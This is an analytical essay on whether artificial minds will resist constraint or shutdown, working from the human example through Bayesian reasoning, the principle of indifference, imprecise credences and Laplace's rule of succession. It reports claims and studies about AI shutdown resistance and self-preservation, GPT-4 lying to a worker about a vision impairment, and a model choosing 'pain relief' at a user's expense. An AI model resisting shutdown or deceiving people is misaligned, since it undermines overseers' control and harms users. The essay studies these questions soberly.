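# Inferring the traits of artificial minds from the human example

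## The question, the human example and the basic terms

Humans are the only general intelligence (one that can work on almost any kind of problem) whose traits anyone has studied at length, so people tend to start from humans when predicting what artificial minds will be like. They might reason, for example, that because humans fear death and dislike taking orders, a sufficiently capable machine may too. Statisticians write the size of a sample as N, and here N = 1, because humans are the only independent example of the whole class available to study. The eight billion people alive today add little to the sample, since they all inherited their minds from the same ancestors.

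Aversion to constraint is a useful trait for testing this kind of reasoning. It is a stable disposition to avoid, resist or remove limits on what one may do, for its own sake. For example, someone has it if she resents a curfew even on an evening when she had no plans to go out. The trait would matter a good deal in machines, because AI developers limit what their systems may do and count on being able to switch them off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the "shutdown problem" as the problem of designing artificial agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. An agent with an aversion to constraint would have a standing reason to interfere with the button.

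### The two arguments

Two common arguments reach opposite conclusions about whether artificial minds will resist constraint. One is that they will, because the only intelligence we know well resists it. The other is that they will not, because nobody has shown that any machine wants anything.

In 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a popular version of the argument for resistance. He told The Economist that practically every entity, as it develops, learns to survive before it learns anything else, and he cited evolution in support. He had gone further that January at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he said the last four years had shown that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026).

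Peter J. Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, replied in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. The Romanian news site Digi24 reported his reply at length. The first of its two parts covers what evolution explains. Natural selection is a historical process in which characteristics that help with survival and reproduction become more common over generations. It doesn't instruct any individual rabbit to stay alive. So even if AI systems did one day go through something like selection, we couldn't tell from that alone what continued operation means for any one system.

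Marshall then distinguishes staying on from staying alive. Even when a rabbit isn't running from a fox, it is breathing, digesting and repairing tissue. Its gut lining absorbs food, and its body uses that food to rebuild the lining every few days. Being alive consists of this activity, and when the activity stops for good, the rabbit is dead. A model that disables a shutdown script has only kept a task going, while the infrastructure around it keeps the model running. Harari conceded to The Economist that it's unclear what death would mean for an AI.

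Marshall concludes only that resistance to shutdown doesn't demonstrate a desire to survive. He grants that such resistance could still be dangerous, and he leaves open whether an AI could ever develop the self-producing organisation of a living thing. Other sources make the stronger claim that artificial minds will not resist. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* traces the goals of organisms back to the "goals" of their genes, which make staying alive a precondition for nearly everything else, and holds that AI systems have no such history. The Quanta essay concludes that there is no reason to fear AIs developing a will to live unless people tell them to.

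Harari's claim also concerns survival, which is different from freedom from limits. A well-fed prisoner serving a long sentence is severely constrained but in no danger. A developer might impose many limits on an AI, such as switching it off, capping its spending or blocking certain websites. If Harari is right, entities will resist the limits that threaten their existence, but his claim gives no reason to expect them to resist a spending cap unless the cap also affects their survival.

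Others reach Harari's conclusion but use the human example very differently. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* holds that machines able to act independently and upgrade their own designs would fall under the same evolutionary laws as bacteria, animals and plants. On that view, humans are just one case of a general law. The computer scientist Stuart Russell starts from the way developers now train AI systems, which is to imitate what people have written and said. In Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he argues that the people who produced that material wanted to stay alive and gain power, so the machines will probably have the same objectives. In his argument, machines get the trait from humans, which is a closer connection than resemblance.

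Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, told a London audience that chatbots "want to survive like we do". But the reason he gave Quanta Magazine hardly depends on the comparison with humans. He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, combines this reason with Russell's in a note quoted in Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*. He says that staying in operation is a stepping stone toward almost any other goal, and that imitating human text may reinforce it. Someone could find either reason convincing and still think that the bare inference "we do it, so they will" is worthless.

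### What "aversion to constraint" can mean

The claim that a machine might hate being constrained can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

They may mean a feeling, the unpleasant experience of being held back. This is the hardest of the four to establish in anything other than oneself, because any test needs a theory that links experience to something an observer can measure. Some theories link it to self-maintenance. *Why LLMs are Not Sentient* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that states are good or bad for an organism because it must constantly rebuild itself or die, and that feelings are how an animal registers this; current AI systems do not rebuild themselves in this way. Other theories rule out behavioural evidence altogether. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (Ciaunica, 2026) imagines an AI that mimics human emotion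 perfectly and begs to go on existing, and concludes that it is at best a functional mimic.

Looking inside the machine doesn't remove the difficulty. Nautilus' *Can AI "Feel" Pain?* describes a preprint by Cameron Berg and his colleagues, who searched 25 large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more text) for internal patterns corresponding to pain. They found patterns distinct from those for fear, sadness and general negativity. When they injected these patterns into the models, the models produced expressions of discomfort and worthlessness. One model pressed a "pain relief" button even when pressing it harmed the user. This evidence goes beyond what the models say, but Berg says that the study doesn't resolve whether such states involve any subjective experience, and that he finds it hard to imagine an experiment that would.

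The phrase can also refer to reactance, psychologists' term for a reaction to lost freedom. When someone takes an option away, the agent tries to get it back or wants it more than before. An experimenter can test for this by offering the same option to similar agents, forbidding it to half of them, and seeing whether that half pursues it harder even though nothing else depends on it. The experimenter needn't settle whether the agents feel anything. Reactance comes closest to the definition of aversion to constraint given above, because the agent responds to the limit itself.

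In instrumental resistance, by contrast, an agent resists a limit only because it blocks some other goal. A courier may argue with a guard at a locked gate, for example, only because he has a package to deliver. We can test for this by removing the other goal, or opening another route to it, and seeing whether the resistance stops. If Hinton's argument works, it predicts only this kind of resistance. The same is true of Marshall's reading of the shutdown tests, such as those in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, because he thinks an unfinished task may be enough to produce the behaviour.

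Finally there is mere talk of wanting freedom. A transcript is enough to establish that a system talks this way, and by itself it establishes little more. Harari accepts the point. Antena 3, in *Autorul „Sapiens" crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*, reports him as saying that an AI can call itself sad, scared or in love without experiencing any of it. Quanta Magazine gives an example of how such statements may arise. In a test, the language model GPT-4 told a hired worker that it needed help with a visual puzzle because it had a vision impairment. The internet is full of accounts of visually impaired people struggling with these puzzles, so the excuse was a statistically likely thing for a person in that position to write. Complaints about rules and bosses are surely at least as common in human writing. (The reverse case is possible too: a system could have a strong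 disposition to get around limits and never mention it.)

In people, the four usually occur together. A teenager whose parents ground him feels bad about it, wants to go out more than he did yesterday, has a party to get to, and says so. Seeing one of these in another person is decent evidence for the rest, because other people are built much as we are. We can't assume that of a machine, so we need separate evidence for each of the four.

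A more radical objection is that the whole vocabulary is too confused to apply to machines. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Rao argues that people attribute to AI "super" versions of traits they see in themselves, such as sentience and intentionality, and that these terms are so badly posed that arguments built on them are nonsense even when the sentences read well. This is a strong objection to loose talk of a machine that "wants to be free". It is much weaker against the last three senses above, because an experimenter can look for each of them without deciding what, if anything, it is like to be the machine.

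### What one example can establish

Suppose that the sense is fixed, and that humans clearly have the trait in that sense. Four different conclusions might be on offer:

- An intelligence can have the trait.
- The trait is common among intelligences.
- Every intelligence has it.
- The next artificial mind will have it.

The human example proves that an intelligence can be averse to constraint, so intelligence as such does not exclude the trait. But humans are living animals, and their example does not prove that a machine can have the trait, at least where the trait is a feeling. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, thinks that a machine could care about its own survival only if it had something like a real body, whose parts depend on one another and on the outside world and can fail. He calls such a machine "not inconceivable", but this does not prove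 that one is possible.

We don't know how common the trait is. The human example is consistent with almost every intelligence having it, and also with humans being a rare exception.

No single example can prove the universal claim, but a single counterexample would refute it. Human Progress mentions two evolved creatures that are counterexamples to a universal drive to survive: the honeybee, whose sting is suicidal, and the male praying mantis, which the female devours right after mating. These cases don't refute Harari's claim about "practically every entity", because it is a claim about what is common. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disputes a different generalisation, the one behind Hinton's argument. She told Quanta Magazine that a person asked to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources and making sure that nobody can stop them. Her example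 is evidence against the idea that anything intelligent with a goal will go to those lengths. It is weaker evidence against the milder idea that such an agent will resist somewhat when someone gets in the way.

One can be confident that the next artificial mind will have the trait without believing that every intelligence does, just as someone who knows about black swans can still expect the next swan to be white. The prediction about the next artificial mind is the conclusion an engineer cares about, but the human example alone isn't enough to justify it.

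The sceptical argument is no stronger. If nobody has shown that a machine wants anything, the reason may be that nobody has found a good way to look. Even a solid demonstration that today's machines lack the trait would show only that a machine can lack it. Human Progress observes that no chess engine resists being switched off when it is about to deliver checkmate. This is a fair counterexample to the claim that anything pursuing a goal resists interruption, but it doesn't settle what a far more capable system will do.

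### Putting numbers on it

Most of what can be proved or refuted has been, and the remaining questions are matters of degree. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A prior is the credence someone holds before taking a piece of evidence into account. How far the evidence should change that credence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

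In an example with invented numbers, someone has a credence of 0.2 that a new AI system has an aversion to constraint. During a long conversation, the system asks its developers to lift a restriction. If 60% of systems with the trait would do this, and 20% of systems without it would too because they learned from many examples of humans complaining, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and the rule is a single multiplication:

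new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying them by 3 gives 0.75. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, or 0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 0.43. The credence has roughly doubled, but the hypothesis is still more likely false than true.

Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 such systems, 20 have the trait, and 12 of those make the request. Of the 80 without it, 16 make the request. So 12 of the 28 systems that make the request have the trait, and 12 / 28 ≈ 0.43.

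The 20 in 100 is a base rate, the frequency of a trait within a class. It is the natural prior when one knows nothing else that sets the case apart, and it strongly affects the result. With a base rate of 2 in 100, the same request would raise the credence only to about 0.06.

The same formula applies to the sceptic's evidence. Suppose the system never makes the request. Systems with the trait stay silent 40% of the time and systems without it 80% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5 and the credence falls from 0.2 to about 0.11. Silence is evidence against the trait, but in this example it is hardly enough to justify the conclusion "they will not".

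The likelihood ratio also depends on which sense of the trait is meant. If the hypothesis is that the system feels confined, then on Ciaunica's view a perfect mimic would plead as convincingly as a system that suffers, so the ratio for the pleading is 1 and the credence does not change.

This arithmetic started from an assumed rate of 20 in 100. Nobody has such a count for the kind of artificial minds at issue, so the prior has to come from somewhere else.

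## Assigning a probability when there is no evidence on either side

To see how much the human example contributes, we need to know what credence would be reasonable without it. Suppose an engineer with no information about any intelligence, human or otherwise, is asked how likely a new artificial mind is to be averse to constraint. Many people would tell her to say one half.

That answer rests on the principle of indifference, under which someone with no grounds for preferring any of several outcomes should believe each of them to the same degree. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921, but the idea is older. Pierre-Simon Laplace had defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones, and his rule of succession, a formula for predicting the next case from a count of past ones, also starts by spreading belief evenly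 over the possibilities. An artificial mind either is averse to constraint or isn't, so each option gets 1/2. The answer is appealing because anyone who said 0.7 would need a reason for leaning that way.

The principle of indifference seems to work well for dice because we already know a lot about them. In *Problems for Probability*, the philosopher of science John Norton attributes the equal chances to the way people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. We rely on that knowledge when we assign 1/6 to each face, and nobody knows anything comparable about artificial minds.

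### Dividing up the options

The answer also depends on how one lists the options. An agent that isn't averse to constraint might be indifferent to it, or might welcome it, as some writers welcome a deadline. With these three options, aversion gets a probability of 1/3. If we then split aversion into mild and strong, two of the four options are kinds of aversion, and its probability goes back up to 1/2, though we have learned nothing about machines.

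*Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008) retells an example from Keynes with the same structure. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which, so we give each the same probability and France gets 1/3. If we merge Ireland and Great Britain into "the British Isles", France gets 1/2.

Using only the finest options, which nobody can split any further, doesn't solve this problem for quantities that vary continuously. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a cube factory shows why. Suppose we know only that the factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. How likely is it that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less?

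- The side is somewhere between 0 and 1 foot, and half of that range is at or below half a foot, so the probability is 1/2.
- The area of a face is somewhere between 0 and 1 square foot. A cube with a half-foot side has a face of 1/4 of a square foot, so the probability is 1/4.
- The volume is somewhere between 0 and 1 cubic foot. A cube with a half-foot side has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic foot, so the probability is 1/8.

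All three are probabilities of the same event, because the cubes with small sides are the cubes with small faces and small volumes. The same thing happens if we treat aversion to constraint as a matter of degree, measured, say, by the share of its reward that an agent will give up to escape a limit. Spreading probability evenly over that share doesn't spread it evenly over the share's square, and nobody has shown that either is the natural unit.

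Defenders of the principle can reply that one description is often better than its rivals, and that we should apply the principle only to that one. Norton finds this far-fetched and gives a case where it can't work. A glass holds a mixture of wine and water, and we know only that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water is then also between 1/2 and 2. If we spread our belief evenly over the water-to-wine ratio, there is a 2/3 chance that the glass holds more water than wine, because 1 to 2 is two-thirds of the range. If we spread it evenly over the wine-to-water ratio, there is a 2/3 chance that the glass holds more wine. Swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns one description into the other, so neither can have a feature that makes it the right one.

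We could instead require that the probabilities stay the same when we swap the words. This rules out both even spreads and makes "more water" and "more wine" equally likely. The physicist E. T. Jaynes hoped to build a general method from requirements like this. But the less we know, the more such requirements there are. Norton proves that if we know only that a quantity is between 0 and 1, the requirements contradict one another, because together they force the probability to be zero everywhere. "Averse" and "not averse" don't have the symmetry of wine and water in any case, since "not averse" covers both indifference and enthusiasm.

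The principle still has defenders. John Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, relies on the intuition that our confidence in any one outcome should fall as the number of possible outcomes grows. For example, if we know only that a stranger's favourite colour is one of two, we should be more confident that it's blue than if it is one of twenty. That seems right to most people, and the principle explains why. But we can apply the principle only once we have settled which outcomes to list, and we don't know how to do that for aversion to constraint.

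### One half for every unknown trait

Even if we settle on "averse or not", we can't give every unknown trait a probability of 1/2. Shutdown is one kind of constraint, so any agent that is averse to shutdown is averse to some constraint. But an agent might hate spending caps and not mind shutdown. If aversion to shutdown and aversion to some constraint each have a probability of 1/2, such an agent has a probability of zero, and someone who claimed to know nothing has to believe that the two traits always occur together.

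The problem grows with the number of traits. Suppose we list ten separate limits, give aversion to each a probability of 1/2, and treat the ten aversions as independent, meaning that knowing whether an agent has some of them doesn't change the probability that it has the others. The probability that the agent is averse to at least one limit is then 1 − (1/2)^10, which is more than 99.9%. We have become nearly certain that the agent is averse to something without having evidence about any of the limits.

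We can also reach the opposite conclusion with equal confidence. Suppose we take twenty human traits, such as curiosity, boredom and the fear of death, and give each a probability of 1/2 in the new machine. If the traits are independent, the probability that the machine has all twenty is (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. This is a weaker argument that artificial minds won't be like us than it looks, because on the same assumptions the chance that the machine has none of the twenty is also about one in a million.

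Independence is also a substantial claim about how minds work, and someone in complete ignorance has no grounds for making it. The probability of full likeness would be 1/2 if the twenty traits always occurred together, and 0 if two of them never could. Giving each trait a probability of 1/2 is compatible with any value from 0 to 1/2 for the whole set.

### Neutral evidence and contrary evidence

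In *Cosmic Confusions*, Norton (2010) argues that it is a mistake to express complete ignorance as a probability. He distinguishes evidence that fails to support a claim from evidence against it. He illustrates this with two theories about other universes, where Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, may have a different value. On one theory, we have no indication of what the value might be. On the other, universes arise through a random process that we understand, and the process spreads the values widely.

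We can ask whether the constant in another universe falls inside some small interval. If we understand the random process, we have good evidence that it doesn't, but if we have no indication of the value, we have no evidence either way. Assigning a low probability in both cases fails to distinguish them, because the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1, so a low probability for the claim forces a high one for the denial.

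Norton proposes a different scale for complete ignorance. A claim gets 1 if our background knowledge guarantees it and 0 if it contradicts the claim. Every other claim gets the same value, which he writes as *I*. These values don't add up as probabilities do. If we know nothing relevant, "the machine is averse to constraint" and its negation both get *I*. "It shares all twenty traits with us" and "it shares at least one" also both get *I*, so the scale produces neither the 99.9% nor the one in a million.

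Norton calls the error behind such figures the inductive disjunctive fallacy. Someone commits it by taking many possibilities about which the evidence is neutral, joining them with "or", and treating the result as well supported. One of his examples is the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's answer to why anything exists. Van Inwagen's argument is that there is only one way for the world to be empty and infinitely many ways for it not to be, so if all are equally probable, the probability of an empty world is zero. Van Inwagen suspected that something was wrong with this argument.

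Norton gives a counterexample to a reply that users of Bayes' rule often make, that enough evidence will eventually make the starting probabilities hardly matter. Somebody who knows nothing about a quantity with infinitely many possible values arbitrarily gives the 135th value a probability of 0.00095 and the 136th a probability of 0.00005. Evidence then rules out every value except these two. By Bayes' rule, she should now be 95% sure of the 135th, although her preference for it comes entirely from her arbitrary choice at the start. This is a real worry for artificial minds, where we don't have a long run of independent cases to correct bad starting probabilities.

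A drawback of Norton's proposal is that an engineer can't multiply the cost of an accident by *I* to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Norton also concedes that nobody has a complete logic that handles both neutral and contrary evidence. He accepts probabilities wherever facts about the case justify them, as with the known chance that a radioactive atom will decay. For artificial minds, the justification might come from facts about how people build them, or from some principled way of weighting all possible minds.

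### When a failed search counts

People who doubt that machines will resist constraint often point out that nobody has found a machine that wants anything. Whether this is evidence against resistance or no evidence either way depends on how good the search was.

Let *d* be the probability that a search finds the trait if the trait is there, and suppose that the search never gives a false alarm. An empty result then has probability 1 − *d* if the trait is present and probability 1 if it is absent, so the likelihood ratio is 1 − *d*. For someone who starts, purely for illustration, with a credence of 0.5, an empty result has these effects:

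| Chance of finding the trait if it is there (*d*) | Credence after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.5 |

This is why a glance around a living room is strong evidence that there's no elephant, but almost no evidence that there's no flea. If nobody has looked, *d* is 0 and the lack of a finding isn't evidence either way.

Many weak searches can add up to a strong one. Ten independent searches with *d* = 0.1 that all find nothing lower the credence from 0.5 to about 0.26. But the searches must be able to fail for different reasons. If developers have trained a chatbot to deny having any wishes, asking it ten times whether it minds its restrictions is hardly better than asking it once.

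Forbidding an option to half of a group of agents can be a good way to search for reactance. If the experimenters know how large an effect they would have noticed, finding no effect is evidence that reactance is absent. Nobody knows *d* for the feeling of confinement, so finding no sign of it is only very weak evidence that it is absent.

### A range instead of a number

Some philosophers represent an opinion with an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities such as 0.1 to 0.9, instead of a single number. They reject the usual assumption that one function, assigning an exact number to each proposition, can represent a person's opinions at a given time. The blog post *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) calls this assumption "Precise Credences". We can picture an imprecise credence as a committee whose members each hold an exact credence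 and revise it by Bayes' rule. The person believes whatever all the members agree on, and has no settled view where they differ.

The philosopher James Joyce, a leading defender of this approach, thinks that the precision of our beliefs should match the precision of our evidence. If we know that a coin is fair, we have an excellent reason to assign heads a probability of exactly 1/2. Assigning 1/2 when we know only that a coin may be heavily biased hides how much less we know. Imprecise credences let us distinguish the two cases by giving the second coin a wide range of probabilities.

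Ranges can also respond to evidence. If the range for aversion to constraint is 0.1 to 0.9 and we get evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the new range is 0.25 to about 0.96. But a range that includes every number between 0 and 1 will never narrow, because for any piece of evidence, some starting probabilities are extreme enough to stay close to 0 or 1 after the update. So we have to leave out the extremes, and it is hard to say why the range should start at 0.1 instead of 0.05. The choice of range is therefore arbitrary, as the choice of a single number was, though less so.

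Adam Elga objects that imprecise credences permit foolish choices. In a version of his argument with made-up stakes, someone offers our engineer two bets, one right after the other, on whether the machine is averse to constraint. Bet A wins her $6 if it is and loses her $4 if it isn't. Bet B wins her $6 if it isn't and loses her $4 if it is. Taking both guarantees a profit of $2. With an exact credence, she will always want at least one of them, because A is favourable above 0.4 and B is favourable below 0.6. But if her credence is 0.1 to 0.9, the committee is split on each bet, so it seems that she may turn down A and then B, missing out on the guaranteed $2.

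One reply is that she should judge the two bets together. Every member of the committee prefers taking both to taking neither, so turning down both is a mistake by her own standards. Elga's side can object that this requires her to accept B once she has turned down A, even though she could have refused B had it come alone and her earlier choice is no evidence about the machine. Defenders can accept this and say that people often have reasons to stick to a sensible plan. I think the reply succeeds in defending imprecise belief, but it means that a range needs an extra rule for making choices, which an exact credence doesn't.

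Roger White's objection concerns learning. Suppose a friend knows whether the machine is averse. She covers the heads side of a fair coin with whichever label is true, "averse" or "not averse", and covers the tails side with the other. She tosses the coin, and it lands with "averse" showing. We now know that the coin landed heads if and only if the machine is averse, so our credences in the two must match. Before the toss, our credence was exactly 1/2 for heads and 0.1 to 0.9 for aversion. When each member of the committee updates by Bayes' rule, their credence in aversion stays the same and their credence in heads changes to match it. Our credence in heads therefore spreads out to 0.1 to 0.9. The same would have happened if "not averse" had been showing. White finds it absurd that looking at a fair coin should make us less certain how it landed, especially when we could predict this before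 the toss.

Defenders reply that we have learned something about the coin, namely that its result now depends on something we know almost nothing about. If we were 90% sure that the machine was averse, seeing the label "averse" would make us 90% sure of heads. Since we don't know how sure to be about the machine, we no longer know how sure to be about heads. This answer seems fair to me, though it's uncomfortable that a person with imprecise credences would sometimes prefer not to look.

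Norton rejects sets of probabilities for a different reason. He thinks they use additive measures to imitate a logic in which support isn't additive, and that we should look for that logic directly. Sets of probabilities are still more useful to an engineer than *I*, his single value for ignorance, because sometimes the same action is best under every probability in the set.

### Agnosticism about artificial consciousness

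The most developed argument that evidence is lacking on both sides concerns consciousness. In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, the philosopher Tom McClelland (2024) starts from evidentialism, the view that an answer should rest on solid scientific evidence rather than intuition or speculation. On biological views, consciousness depends on something about living things, so machines probably can't have it. On functional views, the right organisation is enough, whatever the system is made of. McClelland argues that both camps overestimate what the evidence shows.

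What scientists know about consciousness comes from organisms that are alive and have the relevant organisation. If someone built a machine with the organisation but without the biology, we couldn't use the evidence from organisms to work out which of the two had mattered. McClelland describes this as an epistemic wall. He thinks no evidence settles the matter either way, rather than that strong evidence on each side balances out, so he isn't left with a credence of 50%. This makes his position close to Norton's idea of neutral support. His agnosticism is about the prospects of conscious machines in general, and he thinks it's fine to deny that current language models are conscious. The two positions are compatible if those models lack the organisation that functional views require.

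In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) asks how we should act with so little evidence. The philosopher Jonathan Birch recommends undemanding precautions for any system whose chance of sentience would be "irresponsible to ignore". McClelland replies that any estimate of this chance has such a large margin of error that we often can't tell whether a system meets that threshold. Others would avoid building any AI whose consciousness is uncertain, but people disagree about which systems those are, because some confidently rule out consciousness in current language models and others don't.

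He avoids this problem by asking an easier question, whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. He compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. Sharks lack the cone cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can say they don't without deciding whether they are conscious. We could split the question of aversion to constraint in the same way, and look for reactance first.

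Not everyone accepts that we have no evidence about consciousness in machines. According to *AI and Consciousness*, David Chalmers argued in 2023 for a credence of about 25% in AI consciousness within a decade. Yet Pascal Ludwig says in *Could AI Be Conscious?* that Chalmers and McClelland both start from evidentialism. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) also goes against McClelland's approach, though it isn't a direct reply to him. It presents a model that weighs indicators of consciousness from several theoretical perspectives. It found that the evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, strongly in favour of it in chickens and very strongly in favour of it in humans. The evidence against language models was much weaker than the evidence against ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, and on some perspectives the evidence favoured consciousness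 in language models. If these comparisons are sound, we do have some evidence about machines.

McClelland could answer that they're sound only if the indicators mean the same thing in a machine as in an animal, which he doubts. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates how much can depend on such assumptions. It describes a framework that combines evidence about a system with credences about which level of description matters for consciousness. Changing those credences made almost no difference for a human or a thermostat. For a language model as an optimist would describe it, changing them moved the probability of consciousness from around 10% to around 80% on the same evidence.

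That result makes me think McClelland is right to distrust any single number for such a system. We still know something, because we can confidently rank the human above the thermostat. Other philosophers have reached similarly pessimistic conclusions through different arguments. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness*, concludes that none of the standard arguments for or against AI consciousness establishes much. Babic and Wilson (2026), in *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, examine the main ways of justifying our belief that other people are conscious and find it unlikely that any will work for AI.

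### The burden of proof

Some people would skip this reasoning and say that whoever claims a machine has a trait must prove it, and that we should assume it doesn't until they do.

The rule seems compelling for claims like Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the sun, but we don't need a special rule to reject that claim. We know where teapots come from and have no reason to think that anybody has launched one, and this background knowledge makes the claim improbable. If we had similar knowledge about artificial minds, we could state it and count it as evidence.

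Without such knowledge, the rule gives different results depending on how we phrase the question. "The machine will be averse to constraint" and "the machine will readily accept constraint" both assert a trait. An engineer who installs an off switch and expects the machine to leave it alone is relying on something like the second claim. Each side can present itself as merely doubting the other. T. H. Huxley, the biologist who coined "agnostic", warned against claiming certainty without adequate evidence, and McClelland applies this maxim to believers and deniers alike.

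In court, the burden of proof determines what jurors should do when they are uncertain, not how likely they should think guilt is. They acquit a defendant if they have a reasonable doubt, even though they may think he probably did it, because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) discusses this under the name "inductive risk", the risk of a false positive or a false negative given the evidence available. According to the paper, people can reasonably require different amounts of evidence, but they have to apply their standard consistently across similar cases. Someone who demands a laboratory demonstration before accepting that a machine is averse to constraint, but accepts on a hunch that it's docile, is applying the standard inconsistently.

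Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 units if the machine turns out to be averse to constraint. It's worth buying if the probability of aversion is above 1/20, or 0.05. An engineer who can only place that probability between 0.1 and 0.9 should buy it, even without proof that the machine has the trait. If the safeguard costs 10 units, the threshold is 0.5, which falls inside her range, so she needs either better evidence about the machine or a rule for choosing without it.

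## How far one observation moves a probability

Suppose the engineer now learns that humans are averse to constraint. The oldest rule for using such a fact is Laplace's rule of succession. If *s* of the *n* cases examined so far have a trait, the rule puts the probability that the next case has it at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Here *s* and *n* are both 1, so the probability is 2/3.

### Deriving the rule

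The rule assumes that some unknown fraction of intelligences has the trait, and that before we look at any of them, every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This applies the principle of indifference to the fraction, so it shares that principle's weaknesses.

We can derive the rule by dropping points at random on a line from 0 to 1. The first point is a marker, and its position is the unknown fraction. Each later point stands for one intelligence, which has the trait if its point lands left of the marker. If the marker is at 0.7, for example, each intelligence has a 70% chance of having the trait.

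After we have examined *n* intelligences, the line has *n* + 1 points, counting the marker, which divide it into *n* + 2 gaps. We drop all the points in the same way, so every order of them is equally likely, and the next point is equally likely to land in any gap. If *s* of the intelligences have the trait, *s* points and *s* + 1 gaps lie to the left of the marker. The next intelligence therefore has the trait with probability (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

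Calculus gives the same result. If θ is the unknown fraction, its probability density after the observations is proportional to θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s), and its mean is (s + 1)/(n + 2). After one positive case, the density is 2θ, and the mean is the integral of 2θ² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3.

The engineer's credence rose from 1/2 to 2/3, so her odds doubled from 1:1 to 2:1. On these assumptions, the human example has a likelihood ratio of 2. That makes it slightly weaker evidence than the imaginary system's request to lift a restriction, which had a ratio of 3.

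Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days of recorded history and put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, thinks this calculation may have brought Laplace more ridicule than anything else he wrote. But the rule is for people who know nothing except the count, and Laplace added that the odds are far higher for someone who understands what makes the sun rise.

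The size of the class doesn't affect the probability for the next case. The philosopher C. D. Broad showed in 1918 that this probability is the same whether one draws from a finite collection or an infinite one. Two Swiss mathematicians had already found this in 1799. So the engineer doesn't have to decide how many intelligences there are or ever will be.

### The next case and every case

The probability that the next *m* intelligences all have the trait is 2/(*m* + 2). This is the probability that the marker is to the right of all their points, given that it is to the right of the first point. The marker is the rightmost of all *m* + 2 random points with probability 1/(*m* + 2), and it is to the right of the first point with probability 1/2. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the result.

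That is 2/3 for the next case, 1/2 for the next two, 1/5 for the next eight and 2% for the next 98. We can also reach the last figure one case at a time:

2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 99/100 = 2/100

Each factor is larger than the one before, because every further positive case makes the next more likely. But there are 98 factors, and each is less than 1, so their product is small. We can therefore expect the next intelligence to have the trait and still think it very unlikely that all of them do.

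With a uniform prior, the human example implies a 75% probability that more than half of all intelligences have the trait, and a 1 in 4,950 probability that none of the next 98 has it. The example therefore gives fair support to the claim that the trait is common, slightly less to the claim that the next mind will have it, and almost none to the claim that every mind does.

As *m* grows, 2/(*m* + 2) shrinks towards zero, and more evidence would not change that limit. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) illustrates the problem with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked it up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception, yet on Laplace's assumptions the probability that it holds for all even numbers is still zero. It was zero from the start, because a prior that spreads belief evenly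 over infinitely many fractions gives no weight to each one, including 100%.

In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested a way around this. He gave a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that every case has the trait, and spread the other half evenly over the possible fractions of cases that have it. If every intelligence is averse to constraint, humans were certain to be averse to it, and otherwise the chance was 1/2. The human example doubles the odds of the universal claim and raises its probability from 1/2 to 2/3. The probability that the next mind has the trait is then 8/9, and the probability that the next 98 all have it is 67%, compared with 2% under Laplace's prior.

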